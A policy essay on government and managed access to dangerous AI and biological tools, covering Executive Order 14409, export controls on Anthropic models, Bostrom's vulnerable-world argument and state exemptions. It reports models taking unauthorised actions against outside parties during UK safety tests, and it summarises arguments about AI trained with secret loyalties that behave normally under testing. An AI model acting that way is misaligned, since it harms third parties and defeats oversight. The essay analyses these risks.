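In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a design for managed access that needs no new law. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) ask developers to check users themselves or leave the checks to a platform that hosts their tools. Carter and Butchello based the design on interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

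A developer first assigns the tool to one of four risk levels, based mainly on how much it could help someone cause harm. The level rises if the tool draws on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. A tool that only predicts whether proteins will interact belongs at level 1, while a model trained on data about dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments belongs at level 4. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the higher levels.

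The developer then decides whether to give users a full copy of the tool or access through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to the tool while it stays on the host's computers. Nobody can recall a full copy once it is public, and anyone who has it can remove the safeguards. With an API, the host can watch for unusual requests and refuse them, so users are vetted less strictly.

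| Risk level | Who may have a full copy | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The host checks that a user is legitimate by verifying an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must also give a reason for access might show identification or take a video call, and point to publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the host looks at grant documents or proof of institutional oversight, or speaks to a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature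 when an order looks risky, but they ship physical material rather than software.

No official approves users under this design, and government scientists would go through the same checks as anyone else. But the checks favour people with official backing. A state with a secret weapons programme could supply its scientists with an institution, a grant and a colleague to vouch for them.

A government might also run the platform. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that their laboratories had the computers, legal support and procedures to host such tools. But a platform run by the US government might deter foreign scientists. One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello call for transparent and consistent criteria for access. These would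 make unfair refusals easier to spot but would not stop a government host from misusing its list of users.

### Small laboratories and outbreaks

Tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of NTI's interviewees raised this problem. Carter and Butchello partly address it with flexible criteria, under which a host can accept membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation, in place of a university email address. One interviewee wanted a person to judge these cases because an automated check might reject anyone unusual.

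Carter and Butchello also argue that an API can widen access. Many scientists can't use an openly published model because they lack the computers or the programming skills to run it, and a hosted version solves both problems. It is more useful to a hospital researcher who wants a prediction than to a computer scientist who wants to inspect or rebuild the model. They would therefore count peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for full access whenever possible. An independent researcher could probably pass the lower tests, but would have little to show a host that asked for evidence of a grant or an institution's support.

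To run these checks, hosts also have to pay for computing, legal advice and staff to verify users, and academic teams with high turnover may not keep this up for years. NTI's design relies on research funders to provide cheap computing and shared platforms. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay for a secure environment that small laboratories could use, with fees covering part of its running costs. They also expect data controls to spare some developers other work, because releasing a model openly is less of a worry if the data needed to make it dangerous are hard to obtain.

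In an outbreak, people could die while scientists wait for approval. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, so that scientists can share results as they come in. This exception addresses much of the objection, but it starts only when somebody recognises the outbreak as significant. Scientists who want to prepare for a disease before it spreads would still have to apply, so the guaranteed deadlines matter more for them.

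Vetting people in advance could also save time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a broad access platform for its own biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello suggest that such a platform could treat membership of a funder's network as evidence that a user is legitimate.

### Rules that follow federal money

US rules on risky pathogen research reverse the usual exemption by binding laboratories that take public money, while they may not cover privately funded ones. The NIH guidelines on engineered genetic material, which are central to American biosafety policy, apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the same is true of federal policy on dual-use research of concern. A company funded by investors can therefore do experiments similar to those at a university with NIH grants,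 but with only voluntary commitments to follow.

The pattern arose because a funding agency can attach conditions to its grants without waiting for a legislature, as the NIH did for experiments on human subjects and for early genetic engineering. But a private laboratory can avoid the rules by declining the money. The rules also do not subject the state to an outside check, because the NIH both funds the research and writes the conditions, then leaves much of the supervision to committees at the institutions themselves.

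The federal government issued its most recent guidance on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens in 2024. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace that policy and to prepare a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal funding. Such research was still not covered in February 2026, when Bloomfield and colleagues argued that the same biosecurity policies should apply to private laboratories. If Congress is slow to act, they would accept interim data rules from the NIH, but those too would apply only to NIH grantees.

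### Executive Order 14409

The third design, already in operation, concerns hacking. An AI model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is meant to give defenders a head start.

Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing a model. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which makes the government the first trusted partner. The developer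 and the government choose the other partners together.

Partners need not be large companies. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it sets no criteria for choosing partners and gives excluded organisations no way to appeal. It also rules out any right enforceable against the government in court.

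The limits on the government mostly protect developers. Its access must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the order doesn't require a judge or outside auditor to review what agencies do with a model during the 30 days. The official who decides which models are covered also leads the NSA, which gathers intelligence abroad and could use those models itself.

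A memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI systems the agencies adopt must operate within the law.

The order also states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find every risk. Federal systems that store sensitive details of many models could also become targets for attackers.

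Legal commentators disagreed about whether the order went too far or not far enough. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of its structure but regretted that it was not mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

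On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its advanced Mythos and Fable models. The directive covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut the models down for everyone.

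On 26 June, the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign engineer at one of these organisations could then use Mythos 5, while an American citizen at an unapproved company could not. The letter did not exempt Fable 5.

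The controls ended on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models after an evaluation of the risk of diversion. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic had added safeguards. The company began restoring access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown.

Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the legal power to issue the directive. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in published opinions that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given it authority over such access, which suggests that it had none. The directive relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries,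 including China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

The episode can be read as a reasonable emergency measure or as an abuse. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would want the models, given their reported capabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, called the result an arbitrary form of licensing after release and raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic for a separate dispute over military use of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government had not published the directive when lawyers first examined it, so either reading was hard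 to test.

OpenAI then restricted a release at the government's request, without any such directive. On 26 June, it gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Officials approved the partners one by one, as 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

### The unpublished framework

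Officials finished the order's voluntary framework by its August deadline and presented it to a few large AI companies at the White House on 4 August. They decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models, which the public cannot download, that are state of the art and present a national security risk. The person said that nobody had clearly defined either condition.

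Companies would submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would review it. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees would face limits on using it. Companies often use their most advanced models internally before release, and these limits would restrict that use, which many earlier proposals did not cover. For up to a month, government reviewers might therefore have freer access to the model than the people who built it.

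Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt for now. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering including them. The exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they face fewer obstacles, but it could also harm them if customers come to prefer government-reviewed models. According to Nolan, the exemption leaves the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most outside government review.

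The secrecy itself may favour large companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies could plan for rules their competitors had not seen.

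The administration has partial answers to these objections. Participation is voluntary, and the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Keeping the tests secret also makes sense, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities could guide an attacker. But that doesn't explain why the selection of partners is secret. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press proposed that officials keep the tests classified but publish a simple measure, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it as unanswered questions.

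Critics from opposing political camps doubt that the system is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. If these critics are right, private users cannot get a covered model until the government, which already has it, agrees.

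The Center for American Progress fears political favouritism above all. It warns that an administration operating under secret rules could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case. The think tank accepts, however, that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The disagreement is therefore largely about procedure, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

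The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and gives only a supporting role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency with an established programme for evaluating models. The article would put NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge instead. A civilian evaluator would have less reason than the NSA to want a model's hacking abilities for itself, but it would still answer to the same president.

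### The UK test of July 2026

Giving a government special access to a model can also cause accidents. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off key safeguards against hacking. Evaluators have good reason to do this because safeguards can hide what a model can do, but ordinary customers do not get the models in that state.

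The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service.

Private testing has gone wrong in similar ways, so the British incident isn't evidence that governments are worse at testing than companies. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. The British incident shows that vetting users, the main safeguard in all three designs, is not enough on its own, because the institute would pass any test of legitimacy and its purpose was to make AI safer. Executive Order 14409 requires protections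 for government access, but they are aimed mainly at theft and leaks, and the order does not expressly require agencies to cut a model off from the internet while they test it. The UK institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch this kind of model behaviour earlier.

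## Should the state be trusted with more than private people, or with less?

Each of the three access designs can give a government, or people with its backing, an advantage over other users. Supporters of such advantages see the state as the only body that can protect people from one another, while opponents see it as the body people most need protection from. Both arguments are much older than AI, but each has a newer version based on the expectation that AI will reduce the number of people needed to do great harm. An attacker might need fewer skilled accomplices, and a ruler might need fewer soldiers and informers.

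### The case for exempting the state

In 1919, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. On this view, having identical rules for everyone is at odds with the purpose of the police. A prison officer may lock up a convict to carry out a court's sentence, but it is a crime for a private person to lock a neighbour in a cellar. People accept the ban on private force because they expect the state to use force on their behalf. The mother in the Clearview example may not search for her daughter's face herself, so she has a strong claim that an investigator should be able to.

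Governments also need to study threats to defend against them, which is why the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with their safeguards off. If a ban covered the defenders too, they might not learn of a new method of attack until somebody used it.

Foreign rivals are another reason to exempt the state. A government can punish its own citizens for breaking a ban, but it has no police power over other governments. An army that obeys a ban its rivals ignore may lose a war, which is more serious than the loss of customers a company might suffer in the same position.

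Finally, an exempt agency still has superiors and laws to obey. Voters can remove a government and legislators can cut an agency's budget, but nobody elects hackers or the heads of technology companies. War and intelligence also have their own law, which is one reason EU lawmakers gave for the AI Act's exemption. Rules written for commercial products may fit such work badly. For example, a duty to tell people that software is analysing them would defeat a covert operation against a spy.

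### Bostrom's argument for control of individuals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more drastic reason for strong government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from its economy. Bostrom considers it luck that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult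 to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

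The argument depends on how many people have the capability. If *N* people can each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 capable people, 63 per cent with a million, and above 99.99 per cent with ten million. Bostrom makes the point without this formula, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred.

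Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, so persuasion would help little. If the materials were also easy to get, states would have to catch attackers while they prepared. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones worn around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world output.

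He also discusses milder measures for specific dangers, such as background checks on laboratory staff and making synthetic DNA available only through a few closely monitored providers. These resemble managed access, and someone can support them without accepting the Panopticon.

But Bostrom thinks states can be dangerous too. Some technologies would give powerful actors, usually governments, both the means to cause devastation and a reason to do it. His example is a Cold War in which the side that struck first would survive. Domestic surveillance would not prevent that war and might make it worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing people, conscripting them and spreading propaganda. His remedy is a form of global governance strong enough to prohibit all states from using the technology destructively. A ban on individuals that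 exempts every government therefore addresses only part of the danger he describes.

Restricting a dangerous technology to a few holders reduces the risk only if each is unlikely to use it for harm, and a government at war may be far more likely to do so than a randomly chosen person. As Bostrom notes, the United States used its first atomic bombs on Japanese cities as soon as they were ready.

### What civil rules cost the armed forces

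A law that exempts the armed forces can still affect them through its other provisions. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, Deborah Cheverton (2025) calls the boundaries of such exemptions "porous" because armies and companies use much of the same technology. Cheverton worked for the UK Ministry of Defence for 15 years, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper.

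She describes three ways in which civil rules could burden defence. They could change the commercial products that armies adapt, for instance through rules on general-purpose models. Judges could interpret civil laws in ways that limit domestic counter-terrorism or make agencies liable for harm. The rules could also make development more expensive or riskier. For example, a public register might omit military software but list the commercial model it is built on, which would help an enemy look for weaknesses.

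Limits on police AI illustrate the market effect. If police forces may not buy a tool for covert surveillance, its developer has fewer customers, and an intelligence service may have to pay more for the tool or do without it. Cheverton finds this especially worrying in counter-terrorism and in software that detects patterns for intelligence work.

Vogiatzoglou expected much the same effect from the EU AI Act, but described it as a limit on the exemption rather than a harm to defence. The two disagree more about whether intelligence services should have tools that the police may not use than about how markets work.

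Cheverton's paper is better evidence that an exemption cannot isolate the armed forces from regulation than that regulation has harmed them. She identifies possible costs but doesn't measure them, and gives no example of a military project that a civil rule has stopped. She wants defence officials to help write civil rules, and to save money by adopting civil technical standards and safety tools where they can. She doesn't conclude that the exemptions should simply be wider.

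### The case for binding the state more tightly

A shop can throw out a customer it mistakes for a thief, but police who make the same mistake can jail her. The state can also compel people to supply data, such as passport photographs and tax returns, which are harder to refuse than a supermarket loyalty card. A government can therefore assemble records on a whole population, including people who would never have agreed.

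Governments can also keep people from learning that they were harmed and from suing over it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that lets the US government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that the government would intercept their own messages. The information they needed to show this was secret. If a case goes ahead, the government can ask the court to exclude evidence as a state secret, and sovereign immunity bars many claims for damages unless the legislature has allowed them. A private company has no comparable power to decide whether people may sue it.

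Constitutions reflect this concern. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution begins its main list of guarantees with "No State shall", and American courts generally apply constitutional rights only against government. Under Germany's Basic Law, basic rights bind the legislature, the executive and the courts. In the United States, a person whose private employer reads her letters may have a claim under a statute, but not under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government.

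Constitutional rights bind the state first mainly because ordinary law already restrains private people but might not restrain the state. Parliament can forbid burglary and send the police after burglars. But if Parliament authorises the police to enter any home, no ordinary statute will stop them, so a higher law has to. This does not mean that private conduct is less harmful or should be free of rules. The US Constitution even makes an exception for slavery, an especially grave wrong, which the Thirteenth Amendment bans whoever practises it.

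This division leaves a gap when the state uses private suppliers. US agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers instead of seeking a warrant. A strict rule for the police achieves less if a lightly regulated company can collect the data and sell it to them.

### Coups without soldiers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that limit on their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

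According to Bostrom, the leaders of the failed Soviet coup of August 1991 at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. They still lost within days, partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Software that carried out such orders would have given them a force they lacked.

In one of three mechanisms that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, a head of state or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Staff who went on strike, leaked information or disobeyed orders would then matter much less, because the army and the civil service could function without them.

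The second mechanism is secret loyalty. A developer could train a system to behave normally during tests and later secretly serve a particular person or group. An army might buy robots from a company, check them thoroughly and still find that they obey the company's chief executive on the day of a coup. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The third is exclusive access. If only a few officials or executives control a model that far exceeds human ability in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, they could use it to gain power before anyone else has a comparable tool. Managed access keeps a dangerous capability with a few trusted holders, which also gives them an advantage over everyone else.

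The proposed remedies apply to companies as well as governments. Developers would adopt and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, and these rules would also cover their own executives and government customers. Developers would also audit models for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering and share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading developers more closely. They would buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers so that one compromised system could not take control. They would also ensure that no single person commanded enough military AI to take control.

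The argument relies on a forecast, because armies and ministries still depend on people, and a general who tried to replace them all with software today would fail. It would also be hard to prove that a model has no secret loyalty, so audits could falsely reassure people. But the proposed safeguards are easiest to adopt before anyone holds such power, because a leader who already commands an AI army has little reason to accept limits on it.

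The paper does not simply favour companies over the state, either. Secret loyalties are mainly a danger from the people who build AI, many of whom work for private firms. A law would have to bind both developers and the government, because exempting the government would also exempt the head of state.

### Laws that restrict public bodies more than companies

Some legislatures have decided to trust the state less than private people. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020, but neither ban applied to private businesses. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and restricted both its own departments and private businesses in places open to the public. Such bans are vulnerable when voters become more afraid of criminals than of the police. New Orleans also adopted a ban in 2020, but in 2022 it let the police use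 face recognition again to investigate violent crime.

Conservative states have passed laws of this kind too. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its rules cover everyone, such as a ban on AI designed to encourage suicide or crime, while others differ between public bodies and companies.

| Practice | Texas public bodies | Companies in Texas |
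|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Forbidden if it may lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, or infringe a legal right | No specific ban in the Act |
| Using AI to identify people from biometric data or online images | Forbidden without consent, but only if gathering the material would infringe a legal right | Must inform people and obtain consent to capture biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, with exceptions for security and some AI development |
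| Telling consumers that they are dealing with AI | Required | Required of health care providers |

The ban on social scoring clearly restricts the state more than private people. An insurer or landlord that rated people's behaviour might break another law, but not this ban. The biometric rule is much weaker than it appears, because it forbids a public body to gather material only where doing so would already infringe a right under the constitution or another law. Its definition of biometric data also excludes photographs, video and any data generated from them, which face recognition usually relies on. A police force that compares a suspect's picture with its own mugshots would probably not break the rule.

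The Act's definition of a governmental entity excludes public universities and hospital districts, so a university's campus police appear to be free under the Act to use social scoring, which a city police department may not do. The bans also don't apply to federal agencies in Texas, because the Act covers only bodies of the state and its local governments.

Enforcement also favours the state. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a person whom a state agency had scored could not. Before suing, the attorney general must give the offender 60 days to correct the violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000, payable to the state of Texas. The attorney general also normally defends Texas agencies, so if an agency broke the Act, its usual lawyer would have to sue it for money that would stay within the government.

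The Act restricts public bodies, but it also overrides local rules on the use of AI, which stops local voters from restricting those bodies further. A Texas city that wanted to ban its own police from using face recognition, as San Francisco did, probably no longer could.

Montana holds its public bodies to a stricter rule on AI discrimination than Texas does. Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) limits the use of AI by state and local government, requires disclosure of certain uses and has a responsible person review certain decisions. The governor signed it on 5 May 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under Montana Code Annotated's *Prohibited use of artificial intelligence by government entity* (2025), public bodies may not use AI to manipulate people's behaviour or to classify people in ways that result in unlawful discrimination or a "disparate impact",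 meaning that a group fares worse even if nobody intended it. In Texas, a disparate impact alone does not prove unlawful discrimination under the AI law, whether the user is an agency or a company.

A Montana bill, as originally written, would have banned government use of AI surveillance and face recognition except to find missing people, identify suspects in serious crimes or identify corpses. An official of the state's justice department told legislators that this would limit law enforcement too much (Murphy, 2025, *Conversations begin on government use of AI at Montana Legislature*). This is the usual argument for exempting the state. The bill came from a Republican legislator, but its exceptions resemble those negotiated in Brussels for the EU AI Act.

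In the same session, Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which the Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *AI Legislative Update* lists alongside HB 178. The act requires the state to show a compelling interest before it restricts people's lawful private use of computers. Together, the two laws reverse the usual exemption by protecting private people's freedom to use AI and barring public bodies from certain uses. This suits someone who fears government above all, but it offers little protection against the lone attacker in Bostrom's argument, beyond the restrictions a court accepts as necessary.

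### Where each argument holds

Much of the case for exempting the state, and much of the case against, doesn't depend on AI. Long before computers, police needed powers that other people lack, and governments could jail people and keep secrets on paper. AI strengthens both arguments when it replaces skill or labour. A biological design tool might let an attacker manage with less training, which would increase *N* in the formula above. Software that monitors millions of cameras lets a government do without most of the people it would otherwise need to watch them. A legislature that cites progress in AI for only one of the arguments is ignoring its effect on the other.

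The argument that a state needs an exemption because of foreign rivals is stronger for some uses than for others. A hostile state's hacking tools can damage another country's networks, so its neighbours have reason to study such tools and perhaps to own some. But if a rival scans the faces of its own citizens, its neighbours do not become safer by scanning theirs. Similarly, the need to study threats can justify keeping a dangerous model in a secure government laboratory, but using that model on the public requires a separate reason.

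Other law also fills the gap unevenly. Cheverton explains that the law of armed conflict and wider humanitarian law govern military AI in operations, but not in the other work that armed forces do. A welfare office that scores claimants cannot cite the law of war to show that it is already regulated. For domestic agencies, that depends on whether existing law on policing or public administration covers what the AI does.

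Voters can hold a government accountable only if they can remove it and find out what it has done. This accountability protects foreigners poorly because they have no vote, and it may fail a minority whose surveillance the majority supports. Constantino and van der Linden worry about intelligence services with poor records, and an EU-wide exemption covers those services too. Even where the present government deserves trust, the exemption will also apply to its successors.

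Tight rules for the state restrain governments that obey courts but may do nothing to one that doesn't, so they work best where the danger is lowest. They still help in a country that is only beginning to lose its checks on power, because officials can refuse a plainly illegal order. That protection weakens if AI systems replace the officials.

### Does Bostrom answer the danger of tyranny?

Bostrom himself warns that a surveillance system built for emergencies could become "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever takes power next. He still favors considering such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, and building one takes years.

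He offers several partial answers. One is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must approve before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. Another is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction.

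In a footnote, he considers rulers who might use an AI police force to kill much of their own population. He doubts they would often have reason to, since such a force could keep them in power without killing and automation would make everyone cheaper to support. This offers some reassurance about massacres but none about tyranny, because nobody can remove the ruler he describes.

Bostrom's definition of devastation also leaves out most of the danger. It counts deaths and lost output, so a permanent dictatorship in which few people died and the economy grew would not count as devastation. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that would count a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but does not use it in his main argument. A comparison of the two risks has to count a stable tyranny as a catastrophe in its own right.

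Critics have drawn different conclusions from the same gap. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance as things stand, partly because it could make a totalitarian regime permanent, though the post expresses little confidence in the details. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the same forum, portrays surveillance as Bostrom's cure for everything, and a commenter replied that he discusses its dangers at length. Bostrom does acknowledge the dangers, but he explicitly declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. He therefore hasn't answered the danger, and anyone who cites him as having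 justified such a system overstates his position.

Bostrom's argument is also narrower than a general exemption for the police. He supports the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, and his reasoning doesn't cover emotion recognition at a football match or face searches for shoplifters. Even for mass destruction, structured transparency needs parties outside the agency who can refuse permission. A law that exempted the agency from outside control would remove the safeguard his main answer depends on.

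## Who causes the harms that these bans aim to prevent?

A ban that exempts the state can prevent only the harm that others would have caused, and their share varies widely by type of harm. Criminals commit most recorded data breaches, while governments have run nearly all the large biological weapons programmes. States also make most decisions about whom to detain, because few others can detain anyone.

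### Biological weapons

Historians have firm evidence of offensive biological weapons programmes in at least nine countries. Germany infected its enemies' horses and mules during the First World War. France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union ran programmes at various times between the 1920s and the end of the Cold War, as did Iraq and apartheid South Africa in the 1980s. Lists that include suspected programmes name about twenty countries. Japan used the weapons most, and its army spread plague and other diseases in China before and during the Second World War. Estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

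Private attempts are harder to count, because the total depends on whether it includes everyone who has tried to make ricin at home. Few of them hurt anyone. In 1984, a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker acted privately but learned his skills in a laboratory that an exemption for defensive research would cover.

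The most ambitious private programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. From 1990 it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993, members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have caught the disease, because the sect had used a strain meant for animal vaccines. Its chemical weapons were more effective, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

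Aum's failure suggests that biological weapons are difficult even for a rich group with scientists. But the sect may have lacked advice more than money. Moulange and colleagues cite speculation that it might have succeeded with anthrax if an AI laboratory assistant had helped its scientists solve their technical problems.

These counts compare efforts of very different sizes. A state programme can employ thousands of people for decades, while a private attempt may involve one person with basic equipment. Both counts are also incomplete, since governments hide their programmes and the police may never hear of a private attempt that fails early.

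Recent evidence about AI has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. At least four had links to a state. In one, a user asked for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request.

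Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Because Anthropic chose which institutions to look for, the search can't show whether state laboratories are more dangerous than private ones.

### Would a state want a pandemic?

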